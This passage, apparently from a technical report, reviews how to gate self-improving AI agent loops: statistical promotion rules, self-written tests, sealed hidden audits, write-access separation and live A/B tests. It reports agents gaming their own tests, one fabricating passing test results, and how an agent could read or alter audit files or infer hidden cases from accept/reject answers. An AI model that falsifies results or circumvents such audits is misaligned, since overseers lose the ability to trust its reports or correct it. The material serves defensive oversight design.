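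The 5 percent limit applies to each candidate separately, so a run with 100 worthless candidates could produce up to five false promotions on average. If the agent rarely finds a real improvement, those five could be most of what the gate promotes. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee also assumes one candidate, chosen in advance and tested on fresh tasks. Testing only the best of several candidates on tasks that helped to choose it breaks that assumption, as does reusing tasks from round to round.

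### Other ways to control false promotions

**A paired test of fixed size.** The simplest alternative, McNemar's test, is to decide on the number of tasks beforehand, run them all, and count wins and losses once. With 10 changed outcomes, one might require nine wins, which a worthless candidate achieves 1.1 percent of the time. A candidate that truly wins 80 percent of changed outcomes would pass 38 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent under PACE, which would require eight straight wins. So if the number of tasks is small and fixed, and nobody will look at the results early, McNemar's test detects more improvements. PACE makes more sense when evaluations are expensive and some candidates are clearly better.

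To keep the chance of any false promotion in the run within 5 percent, one can divide that allowance among all the candidates. For 100 candidates with equal shares, PACE's threshold would rise from 20 to 2,000, which takes 19 straight wins to reach. The gate in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* gives each new edit a shrinking share, so the total stays within the allowance however long the run lasts. Dividing the allowance suits changes where a single mistake would do serious harm. For other changes, it will probably reject too many real improvements.

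**A limit on the false share of promotions.** *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a gate called TRUST that becomes more lenient as promotions accumulate, because one mistake among ten promotions raises the false share less than one mistake out of one. If the target is a false share of at most 10 percent over 20 rounds, with the allowance spread evenly across them, the first candidate must reach a stake of 200. The threshold falls to 100 after one promotion and to 20 after nine, which is the same threshold as in PACE.

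TRUST also lets a language model, before it sees any test results, assign a larger part of the allowance to candidates that look promising. One further setting loosens the test by allowing a small loss, so the gate can accept candidates roughly as good as the incumbent. Another tightens it by requiring more evidence from tasks that earlier rounds have already used. With both set to zero, TRUST uses the same kind of bets as PACE. The guarantee depends on the second setting being large enough to cover the bias from reuse, which a team can't know without checking on fresh tasks.

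**Using new tasks in every round** removes the bias from reuse, but not the winner's curse within a round. Getting enough of them is hard because each needs a reliable way to tell success from failure. In one small experiment by Hu and Tang, redrawing the tasks each round didn't improve the final gain.

#### Whether stricter gates produce better agents

Fewer false promotions don't guarantee a better final version. Hu and Tang registered their hypotheses in advance, then ran loops with the greedy rule and three stricter gates. None of the three did better than the greedy rule over whole runs. McNemar's test did much worse on TREC, ending 7.4 points behind with one model and 12.3 with another. A gate that picked the best candidate on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points behind on average, which could be due to chance.

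The stricter gates probably rejected real improvements. With 16 items, even a large gain may change only a few outcomes, and McNemar's test requires at least five wins. PACE, which wasn't used in these runs, requires eight. Hu and Tang's greedy loops also did little harm. On Banking77, where their earlier runs had suggested that the greedy rule made the agent worse, the final versions scored 0.6 points below the starting point, well within the noise.

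Gao and colleagues report the opposite. They tested loops that edited several parts of the harness, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. Under the greedy rule, 45.6 percent of promotions were false, compared with 2.8 percent under TRUST. TRUST also had the highest average final gain of the gates they compared, at 24.8 points. The largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 5.0 points under the greedy rule and 0.05 points under TRUST.

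The two studies used different models, edits and gates, so they don't settle which gate is best in general. But in both, the scores used for selection could mislead. A lenient gate may be better if an audit will catch an overall decline, and a stricter one if each promotion goes straight to users. Where practical, a larger test set helps any gate. In Hu and Tang's greedy loops on TREC, increasing the test set from 16 to 256 items raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model, though it made no clear difference on GSM8K.

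### Counting repairs and new failures separately

A net gain can hide losses. An agent that proposes changes after studying its failures may fix ten failed tasks and break eight that used to work. The total rises by two, but users who relied on those eight tasks will notice only the new failures.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, base a gate on this distinction. They measure three quantities:

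- Z, the share of tasks on which the incumbent fails
- L, the gain from tasks that failed before, as a share of all tasks
- D, the average size of the change on tasks that succeeded before

The true gain is then at least

L − (1 − Z)D

Suppose the incumbent fails on 30 percent of tasks and the candidate fixes a third of those, so L is 10 points. If performance on the other tasks changes by 5 points on average, the overall gain is at least 10 − 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 points. If it changes by 15 points, that minimum falls to −0.5 points, so the candidate might be worse overall.

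The "Two-Gate" rule sets a minimum for L and a maximum for D, then checks that the gain would still be positive if every estimate were off by its margin of error. This is cautious because D counts improvements on previously successful tasks as possible losses. A second version counts only the losses, so it can approve some improvements that the first can't.

Separating the tasks by whether the incumbent solved them can make noise look like a real change. Suppose the incumbent solves a task half of the time but fails it in the first run. Rerunning the incumbent unchanged will "repair" that task half of the time. Similarly, some earlier successes will turn into failures. The remedy is to divide the tasks using one set of results, then run both versions again and compare only the new results. Cai and colleagues did this in a small experiment on data-science programming tasks, with three fresh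 runs of each version.

In that experiment, the gate had only 48 tasks to work with and approved two of the agents' 288 outputs. On separate tasks, about 95 of the outputs seemed to meet the minimum for repairs and the maximum for other changes. Meeting those limits didn't ensure an overall improvement, so most of the rejections may have been right. But further runs confirmed that at least one rejected candidate was better than the incumbent, by 5.6 points or more on the separate tasks. The gate had rejected it because its repairs, estimated at 14.6 points, could have been as low as 3.8 within the margin of error, and the minimum was 5.

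Cai and colleagues also prove that checking an agent's improvements takes more evaluations as the agent gets better. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time can improve by at most 1 percentage point, and telling such a small gain from a small loss takes many evaluations. In the worst case, the number needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining room for improvement. A loop may therefore stall because verifying the next improvement would take too many evaluations, even though the agent is still finding improvements.

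### A keep-better rule on four benchmarks

Many loops use a simpler method, which is to score candidates on tasks the agent didn't learn from and keep the best one. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) tests this with a system called RSEA. The agent uses its results on one group of tasks to write itself a strategy, a list of skills and a set of procedures. The system then scores the new version on a second group, the validation tasks, and saves it only if it beats the best validation score so far, including the score of the original agent with no notes. A version that ties with the current draft can be used as the starting point for the next rewrite, but it doesn't replace the saved one.

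The researchers compared RSEA with ReAct, the basic agent without notes, and with Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which the agent keeps rewriting its notes without checking them on validation tasks.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | ReAct | RSEA | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 134, five runs each | 64.6% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 30 | 16.7% | 13.3% | not tested |
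| tau-bench retail (customer service) | 60 | 41.7% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 100 | 0.429 | 0.437 | 0.136 |

The gain on ALFWorld is statistically significant. On GAIA and tau-bench, RSEA did worse than ReAct by a single task. On WebShop, every rewrite lowered the validation score, so RSEA returned the original agent with no notes. The scores of 0.437 and 0.429 therefore come from the same agent, and the difference between them is noise.

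Nguyen and colleagues credit the validation rule with making this kind of loop safe. The collapse of Dynamic Cheatsheet on WebShop fits that view, but Dynamic Cheatsheet and RSEA differ in more than the rule. A more direct test removed only the separate validation tasks from RSEA. That version scored 100 percent on the tasks used to select it and 66.7 percent on the ALFWorld test, where the normal system scored 67.3 percent. Separate tasks made the selection score a much better guide to test performance, but hardly changed how well the final agent performed on the test.

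The rule is still greedy, so the winner's curse applies. On tau-bench, the best validation score rose from 0.20 to 0.36 over the run, but the final version did no better than ReAct on the test tasks. "Never significantly worse" also means little with so few tasks. If two versions differ on 30 percent of 60 tasks, the measured difference in their scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so a real loss of 10 points could easily go undetected.

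## Keeping the deciding test out of the agent's reach

The statistical rules for promoting a candidate all depend on valid test scores. If the agent wrote the tests or can change them, adding tasks and tightening the threshold won't solve the problem, because the rule will reliably promote whatever passes the agent's tests.

Suppose the agent working on the room-booking site wrongly assumes that a meeting can't start at the moment the previous one ends. It writes code that refuses an 11:00 booking after a 10:00–11:00 meeting, then a test that expects the refusal. The test passes every time. The agent hasn't cheated, but the site turns away valid bookings, and the test will fail if a later agent fixes the mistake.

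### Why an agent's own tests miss its mistakes

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes three ways that tests an agent writes for its own code can mislead. An agent that works until its tests pass may satisfy the tests but not the specification. Its code and tests may both rest on the same misreading of the specification, as on the booking site. Or the code may be right but the tests incomplete, so that a later change can break an untested feature unnoticed.

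Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a faulty program affects the tests a model writes after it. They had five models write short programs and kept the faulty ones that failed no more than half of the benchmark's tests. The models then wrote their own tests. A test caught a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty program caught about 14 percent of the faults, compared with about 25 percent for tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone.

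Writing more tests didn't close the gap. With one prompting technique, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but the smaller set, written from the description alone, still caught more faults. Tests written from the description ran nearly the same share of the code as the others, and in many cases they triggered the faulty behaviour less often. The other tests probably reached the fault but had the faulty answer as their expected result, although Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check the expected results directly.

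*Coding Triangle* (2025) similarly found that models' accuracy on test cases they had written themselves exceeded their accuracy on the real ones by up to 40 percent. When a model generated only the inputs and a correct program supplied the expected outputs, the gap was at most 5 percent. Wrong expected answers therefore seem to inflate accuracy more than easy inputs do.

Passing self-written tests is therefore weak evidence that a change is correct. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Cuadron and Gupta, found that such tests barely lowered the chance of an uncaught mistake. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, by Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), examined 5,000 attempts to repair bugs in open-source projects. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4 percent of its attempts and solved 71.8 percent of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote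 them in 97.6 percent and solved 63.4 percent. Many of these files hardly test anything. Claude Opus 4.5's contained about four statements that print a value for every one that checks a value.

Those two models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four models, asking two to write more test files and two to write none. Each model's number of solved tasks changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant. The results don't rule out a modest benefit from writing tests, since Kimi's success rate could have fallen by as much as 6.4 points when it stopped writing them.

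Self-written tests did much better in Sion and April's own experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web services from precise specifications, five times each, and all 15 programs were correct. The researchers then ran the tests on 46 faulty versions of the services to see whether they would catch the faults.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The agent that built the service | 85.1% |
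| The same model in a fresh conversation, from the specification alone | 90.6% |
| The same model in a fresh conversation, then shown the program | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, working in the same two steps | 85.1% |

A fresh conversation helped, but switching to another company's model didn't, at least for this pair of models. The fresh testers also did extra work, and after seeing the program they received altered versions that their tests had missed, so some of their advantage may come from this extra effort rather than their independence. An agent's own tests are clearly worth having when it builds a small service, but they become a problem when they decide what gets promoted, round after round.

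### Ten rounds of rewriting a game player and its tests

Guo and colleagues set up such a loop with Atari games. The agent had to improve a policy, a program that chooses each move in the game. Every run started with a weak policy and a set of tests. In each of ten rounds, a language model read the current policy, the tests and their results, then submitted new versions of the policy and the tests.

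The agent's tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1. The researchers separately measured how well the final policy played by averaging its results over 30 complete games that the agent never saw. These games also ran under slightly different conditions. For instance, the game might repeat the previous move instead of making the new one.

With seven models and five games, there were 35 pairs. All 35 ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 of the final policies played worse than random button-pressing. GPT-5.5's policies passed all of its own tests in every game:

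| Game | Random play | Human player | GPT-5.5's final policy | Its self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,669 | 272 | 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 879 | 1.00 |

The figure of 15 policies worse than random slightly exaggerates the problem. Six of them were in Pong, where they lost every point and scored −21, barely below random play at −20.7. In the other four games, 9 of 28 policies were worse than random. The agents also didn't know about the changed conditions, so they couldn't write tests for them. Some of the gap between the self-score and real performance therefore comes from missing information rather than careless testing.

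An agent can end with a bad policy because it never found a good one, as seems to have happened in most of the Pong runs, or because it found a good one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Close to 100 percent of its tests passed throughout, so nothing the agent could see distinguished the good versions from the bad ones.

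A gate can prevent only the second failure, by blocking changes that would replace a good policy with a worse one. It doesn't help if the agent never finds a good policy.

### How the sealed gate works

Guo and colleagues' remedy is SEAL, short for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. It adds a sealed audit, which is a held-out test whose contents and scores the agent can neither see nor alter. The audit is an ordinary scoring program that plays the game on hidden cases. These cases are separate from the agent's tests and from the games used for the final measurement. Each round goes as follows:

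1. Check that the candidate runs. If it doesn't, keep the incumbent and answer "reject".
2. Run the candidate's own tests and store the self-score for later analysis. It plays no part in the decision.
3. Score the incumbent on the hidden cases.
4. Score the candidate on the same cases.
5. Set a tolerance, which is either a fixed percentage of the incumbent's score or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger.
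6. If the candidate's score is no lower than the incumbent's score minus the tolerance, promote the candidate's policy and tests together. Otherwise, keep both the incumbent's policy and its tests.
7. Tell the agent "accept" or "reject", and nothing else.

Suppose the tolerance is 10 percent with a minimum of 1 point. If the incumbent scores 20, the candidate needs at least 18. If the incumbent scores 5, 10 percent is half a point, so the minimum applies and the candidate needs at least 4.

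The tolerance is there because scores vary by chance. Without it, the gate would reject about half of the candidates that play exactly as well as the incumbent.

Step 6 restores the tests as well as the policy because a rejected candidate may have come with easier tests. If those tests stayed in place, the agent would use them to judge its next attempt.

SEAL blocks clear losses but doesn't require a gain. A candidate that changes nothing will usually pass, which is a false promotion by this report's definition. When each promotion has to be a real improvement, one of the statistical promotion rules should replace step 6 and be applied to the hidden scores.

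### Which parts of the gate matter

Guo and colleagues compared SEAL with four simpler protections on Breakout. The first let the agent make its tests stricter but never weaker. The second required the policy to beat a trivial policy. The third, the self-test gate, kept the incumbent's policy and tests unless the candidate passed a check based on the agent's own tests. The fourth used SEAL's audit but showed the agent the audit scores after a rejection. Each figure is the average final score from three runs.

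| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Beat a trivial policy | Self-test gate | SEAL | SEAL, scores shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
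| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

The first two rules did worse than no protection for four of the six models. Neither rule compares the candidate with the incumbent, so an agent can obey either one and still perform worse than before. A test can become stricter about situations that rarely come up in play, and a trivial policy is easy to beat.

SEAL did better with five of the six models when the agent could not see the audit scores, and equally well with the sixth. If showing the scores made no difference, all five differences would favour hiding them only about 3 percent of the time. The sizes of the differences are much less certain, because each figure comes from only three runs and Doubao's three SEAL runs spanned 52 points.

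The number of proposals varied between the runs in this table, so some of SEAL's advantage could come from extra attempts. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison, again on Breakout, in which four models made equal numbers of proposals under each condition.

| | No protection | Self-test gate | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Average fall from the run's best score | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

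The best scores reached during the runs were similar in all three conditions, so SEAL helped by preserving good policies, not by finding better ones. The self-test gate, which has no hidden audit, still gained 6.2 points, compared with SEAL's 7.7. This suggests that most of the benefit came from being able to keep the old version.

The larger table suggests the opposite. For the five models that finished there, the self-test gate averaged 9.6 points, about the same as no protection (9.8), while SEAL averaged 21.6. SEAL beats no protection across the experiments, but they don't show how much of its advantage comes from hiding the audit. Keeping the incumbent until a candidate passes some check takes little effort, so it makes sense even where nobody has built a sealed audit yet.

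SEAL also did well in three other games. Across 12 pairs of models and games, it raised the final score in nine, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score in Ms. Pac-Man rose from 204 to 1,092. In Pong, GPT-5.5 went from −21 to −6, but DeepSeek and MiniMax stayed at −21.

### A limit on evidence the agent can see

A cleverer analysis of the agent's own tests can't always replace an audit. Guo and colleagues' limit on b − a, the gap between how often a gate accepts good candidates and bad ones, applies to every gate that relies only on evidence visible to the agent. Written in terms of errors on harmless and harmful candidates, it is

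false rejections + false acceptances ≥ 1 − TV

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the two groups in how often any pattern in that evidence appears. A gate accepts whatever fits a particular pattern, so its acceptance rates for the two groups can differ by at most TV.

If TV is 0.3, the two error rates add up to at least 70 percent, so a gate that rejects only 10 percent of harmless candidates must accept at least 60 percent of harmful ones. If almost every candidate has a self-score near 1.00, the TV from that score alone is close to 0.

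Under the formula, self-written tests can still be useful, since TV may be high for some tasks. An audit may not help, and one that repeats the agent's mistaken assumption adds nothing, however well the audit is hidden from the agent.

### How much each answer gives away

Even an answer of only "accept" or "reject" reveals something about the audit. An agent can compare accepted candidates with rejected ones and gradually fit its work to the hidden cases. *VERSE* (2026) and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) limit this effect by counting the sequences of answers the agent could receive.

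Suppose the audit has 500 pass/fail cases and the loop runs for 10 rounds. With two possible answers per round, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. If the agent learns nothing else about the audit, each sequence leads to one final version, apart from the agent's own random choices. So the audit is in effect choosing among at most 1,024 versions. For N possible versions and n cases, a standard result says that the chosen version's audit score will exceed its true average by no more than

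√(ln N / 2n)

on average. For 1,024 versions and 500 cases that is 8 percentage points. If the agent instead sees the exact score, there are 501 possible answers in each round, and the limit rises to 25 points. These are worst cases, and the usual error will be much smaller.

A long loop loses this protection. After 100 rounds of one-bit answers, the limit is 26 points, about the same as after 10 rounds of exact scores. *What Fits* shows that the limit is lower when acceptances are rare, because only their positions in the sequence matter. With five acceptances in 100 rounds, it is about 13 points. Either way, a loop that runs for hundreds of rounds needs new audit cases periodically.

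A one-bit answer, however, gives the agent little help. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, the agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. When the message named the failing test, they fixed between a quarter and a half.

Using two separate sets of tests avoids most of this conflict. The first helps the agent repair its work and can return details. In Sion and April's design, the builder receives the input that caused the failure and a description of what went wrong, but not the test code. The second is the sealed audit, which returns only "accept" or "reject".

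### Where a sealed audit goes wrong

**The audit can rank the worse version higher.** In a longer Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SEAL accepted a second policy because it scored 14.2 on the audit, compared with 12.7 for the first. In the final measurement, the second policy scored 13.8 and the first 17.6. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates, which scored between 5.7 and 8.0 on the audit, so the run ended at 13.8. That was still slightly better than the unprotected run, which ended at 12.2.

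More hidden cases would make chance errors like this less likely. But more cases of the same kind won't correct errors caused by differences between the audit's conditions and those of real use.

**Small losses can add up.** Each candidate only has to match the incumbent's score minus the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 percent, a policy could lose 10 percent in every round and still pass each time. After ten rounds it would have about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) of its starting score. To prevent this, the gate can also reject any candidate that scores more than, say, 10 percent below the best version accepted so far. A lucky score could set that bar too high, so it helps to rerun the best version on new cases before relying on its score.

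A hidden test set may be too small to show that an improvement is real. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that sets aside some test cases at the start and never shows them to the agents. In the largest example, the score rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. The paper treats this as good evidence that the improvement was general, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of only two cases. If only two outcomes changed, there is a one in four chance that both would be improvements by luck alone. The paper is more cautious about its other hidden sets, which had four to eight cases, and recommends not setting any aside when there are fewer than 20 cases in total.

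**The audit program may have bugs.** In Sion and April's study, the software that ran the tests couldn't handle a common type of test and recorded each one as a failure. If the tests from the best-performing setup had been used to accept or reject programs, they would have blocked 14 of 15 correct ones. The researchers learned of the bug because the agent that built the programs was given descriptions of the failures and replied that the tests were being called wrongly. An agent that sees only "reject" can't point out such an error. After the fix, the same tests would still have blocked 8 of the 15, largely because a few of them checked for behaviour that the specification didn't require.

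Running the audit first on a version known to be good exposes errors in the audit before they block a candidate, as with any hidden test. The audit should also fail a version with a planted fault.

### Who holds write access

The safest arrangement is to run the audit on a separate machine, under an account that the agent can't use. If the agent's own account can open the audit files, the agent could still read or change them after being told not to. The agent submits a candidate, and the other machine fetches it, scores it and returns the result. That machine should run the candidate in a sandbox, because the agent wrote the code and it could otherwise read the hidden cases or change the score.

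| Item | Agent | Audit process | Person in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate and the agent's own tests | Read and write | Read | Read |
| Existing tests that the agent may consult | Read | Read | Read and write |
| Hidden cases and expected answers | None | Read | Read and write |
| Scoring code and tolerance | None | Run | Read and write |
| Audit scores | None, only "accept" or "reject" | Add entries | Read |
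| Log of the agent's actions | Read | Add entries | Read |
| Setting that selects the live version | None | Write | Write |

The test log also needs to be out of the agent's reach, because agents can fabricate test results. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that rewrites its own code, in which a model sometimes wrote out passing results for tests it had never run. A record counts as evidence only if the program that ran the tests wrote it. Likewise, if the measure is sign-ups on a live site, the agent should not be able to write to the counter.

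In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) built such restrictions into the software that runs the agents. Each agent in L3M has a grant, a list of what it may read, write and contact. An agent can't widen its own grant, and any agent it starts receives a grant no wider than its own. Only the software that runs the agents writes the log. For some build files, L3M also stores a fingerprint of the exact text that a person approved. If an agent edits the file, the fingerprint no longer matches and L3M won't run the file. The same method would also work for a scoring script.

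L3M can run agents that try to improve other agents, or L3M itself. Many of its safety properties are theorems that a computer checks whenever the code changes. An agent can't install a change that breaks one of these theorems, but it could rewrite the theorem so that the change passes. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the optimising agent hold the specification and the evaluation criteria, under a separate grant. They report no measured gain from self-improvement, so this part of L3M is a design that still needs testing.

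Strict limits on an agent can make it less capable. On 37 command-line tasks, L3M's success rate within three attempts fell from 41.7 to 27.0 percent when the agent lost access to the shell, the program through which it types commands. But with an unrestricted shell, an agent could reach L3M's permission files. Moving the audit to another machine avoids this tradeoff, because the agent can keep its shell and still be unable to reach the hidden cases.

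To test the separation, a person can log in with the agent's account and try to read a hidden case, edit the scoring code, delete a log entry and switch the live version. Every attempt should fail. The backups and the project's version history need the same test, because an old copy of the audit is as useful to the agent as the current one.

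## Measuring the effect on live data

A sealed audit works when someone can write down the right answers in advance. That isn't possible for a headline meant to increase sign-ups, because the result depends on how visitors react. A team has to show the headline to visitors and count the sign-ups.

Park and Choi's sign-up experiment, the source of several earlier examples, compared a gate that had such a count with two that didn't.

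### Three gates for one sign-up page

In each cycle, the agent edited the landing page, the sign-up steps or the marketing text. A gate then accepted the edit or restored the previous version. The agent, its tools and its task stayed the same, and only the gate changed:

- The claim gate accepted every edit that the agent described as an improvement.
- The judge gate used a stronger model than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the differences from the live version and its own past verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject an edit by default, and warned that decorative additions can make a page heavier and cost sign-ups.
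- The counter gate accepted an edit only if the number of sign-ups rose.

The sign-ups came from a program that simulates visitors. It calculates the chance that a visitor signs up from four properties of the page: whether it has a clear button to press, its size, the number of steps and the length of the text. The program reuses the same random numbers throughout a run, so the count can change only if the page does. The program ran on a network that the agent couldn't reach. Before each run, Park and Choi had the agent try to fetch a secret string from that network, and they started the run only if the attempt failed.

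Each of the three gates handled three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but sign-ups fell or stayed the same in 30 of them (56 percent). Each gate happened to get 10 bad edits and 8 good ones. The published rates imply the counts below. The sign-up figures are averages over three runs that started at about 33.

| Gate | Bad edits accepted, of 10 | Good edits rejected, of 8 | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
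|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's claim | 10 | 0 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge model | 4 | 3 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Conversion counter | 0 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The judge accepted 40 percent of the bad edits and rejected 37.5 percent of the good ones. That is better than accepting everything, but 9 of the 18 edits picked at random would include at least five good ones, the number the judge accepted, about 32 percent of the time. The counts are too small to show that the judge did better than chance.

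The judge's reasons sound sensible, but four of its decisions led to fewer sign-ups. It approved a styled opening section with a list of benefits, and sign-ups fell by 23. It approved a short piece of social proof (evidence that other people use the service) above the button, and sign-ups fell by 10. It rejected two rewrites because it thought they had broken some links, but they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups. The judge could work out the page size and text length from the files, but not how much either would affect these visitors.

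### From 33 sign-ups to 104, then back to 91

One run under the claim gate went like this:

| Cycle | Edit | Effect | Sign-ups afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 33 |
| 1 | Removed two early steps | +14 | 47 |
| 2 | Wrote a headline about the benefits and added a clear button | +48 | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | +9 | 104 |
| 4 | Added social proof above the button | −6 | 98 |
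| 5 | Put an email field on the landing page | −1 | 97 |
| 6 | Added a quote from a named customer | −6 | 91 |

The loop's log records six improvements, and nothing in it shows that the agent should have stopped after the third cycle. The run still ended far above its starting point, so the agent did useful work, but stopping then would have produced a better result.

A gate can use the live count without showing it to the agent. In three extra runs, Park and Choi told the agent only whether the counter gate had accepted its edit. Those runs ended at 122, 104 and 104 sign-ups, compared with 130, 117 and 92 when the agent also saw the numbers. With so few runs, a moderate difference could go unnoticed, but the agent didn't need the numbers to make progress.

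### A task where the judge made no errors

A second task had five requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge accepted every edit that met an additional requirement and rejected every edit that didn't. The claim gate still did badly, as half of the edits it accepted were useless.

The judge's accuracy depended on what it could read. In an early version of this second task, the judge received shortened files, and 17 percent of the edits it accepted were useless. That share fell to zero after Park and Choi gave it the complete files, the differences between versions and its past verdicts. A judge with full access may be enough to verify a loop's edits when someone can check the goal in the files.

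### A live service whose numbers stayed flat

A real case prompted the experiment. A consumer web service ran an agent loop for 61 cycles over about six weeks, and the loop evaluated its own cycles for success. It evaluated 57 cycles and accepted them all. Over the same period, visits, sign-ups, payments and the number of pages indexed by search engines were zero or flat.

The loop counted a cycle as successful if it produced a new way of analysing the problem. The agent noticed that nothing was improving, but the loop counted that observation as another new analysis and continued.

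The operators then had a separate program read the service's real figures. Each cycle had to start by checking how many days the figures had been flat, and after too many flat days the gate rejected cycles that produced only analysis. The agent soon switched from analysing to releasing changes. Park and Choi don't report that this brought in more users. Because the case involves a single service and no comparison group, they treat it as motivation for the experiment, not as proof.

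### How far these results apply

The counter gate has a perfect record by definition, because the same count determined both whether to accept an edit and whether accepting it was a mistake. Only the error rates of the other two gates are informative, and they come from one agent, one judge model and three runs per gate.

The simulated visitors are a bigger limitation. The simulator doesn't model the trust a customer's quote could earn, so a quote can only do harm, by making the page longer and heavier. Real visitors might have responded to it as the judge expected. Park and Choi acknowledge that other settings would change the error rates, and claim only that there is a gap between gates with access to the outcome and gates without it.

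The simulator also returns its result immediately and without noise. Sign-ups on a real site vary by chance, so the greedy rule, "accept if sign-ups rose", would accept nearly half of all worthless changes.

A judge may also do better on a platform with a long record of past experiments. In *A/B Agent*, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that proposes changes to the product recommendations in a shopping app. They had a language model score proposals, then compared the scores with the results of live tests. The overall score had an AUROC of 0.87 for telling proposals that raised the main metric from those that lowered it. This means that if one proposal of each kind were picked at random, the score would rank them in the wrong order about one time in eight. That is accurate enough to help choose which candidates to test first.

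### How few plausible ideas succeed

A failure rate of 56 percent is no worse than that of ideas from people, so it may not be another product of the simulator. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) summarised experiments at Microsoft, where teams build features because they expect them to help. About a third of the ideas improved the metric they were meant to improve, a third made no statistically significant difference, and a third made it worse.

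Success is rarer still on products that people have been tuning for years, such as Bing (15 percent) and Airbnb's search (8 percent).

### Running a test with real visitors

Most of the work in an A/B test comes before the first visitor arrives.

1. Choose the target metric and the guardrail metrics. A guardrail metric is something the change isn't meant to improve but mustn't damage, such as loading time, refunds or complaints. Write down the largest acceptable loss for each.
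2. Check the logging.
3. Assign visitors at random, and give each visitor the same version on every visit.
4. Fix the duration in whole weeks, since weekend visitors can differ from weekday visitors.
5. Begin with a small share of visitors, and increase it if nothing breaks.
6. After promotion, keep a small group on the old version.

#### Guardrails

Guardrails need a limit on acceptable loss because a short test can easily find "no significant harm" even when there is some. Jiang and colleagues tested five of their agent's strategies on the live app, each for one or two days on 10 percent of traffic. The target was cart GMV (gross merchandise value). The guardrails included the value of sales across the whole platform, which is a broader measure, and the value of sales from live streams, which compete for the same customers. The brackets below give confidence intervals, and the last column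 applies a hypothetical limit of a 1 percent loss.

| Strategy | Cart GMV | Live-stream sales | Does the interval rule out a loss above 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | +2.7% (−0.2 to 5.6) | −0.6% (−2.0 to 0.7) | No |
| Agent, first | +1.1% (−3.4 to 5.6) | −1.2% (−2.6 to 0.1) | No |
| Agent, second | +2.6% (0.2 to 4.9) | −1.1% (−2.5 to 0.2) | No |
| Agent, third | +2.9% (0.4 to 5.4) | −0.1% (−1.6 to 1.4) | No |
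| Agent, fourth | +3.3% (1.4 to 5.1) | +0.3% (−0.8 to 1.4) | Yes |
| Agent, fifth | +4.8% (2.4 to 7.3) | +0.8% (−0.4 to 2.1) | Yes |

None of the six caused a statistically significant loss of live-stream sales, so all six would pass if the rule were to reject only significant harm, but only two pass if the rule requires evidence of safety.

The fifth strategy probably did raise cart GMV, but sales across the whole platform rose by only 0.2 percent, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.8. The results don't clearly show that the fifth strategy beat the experts' strategy, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that it did. Assuming the brackets are 95 percent intervals, the difference between the two strategies is 2.2 points, with an interval from about −1.6 to 5.9. The fifth strategy was also the best of five attempts, so the winner's curse applies.

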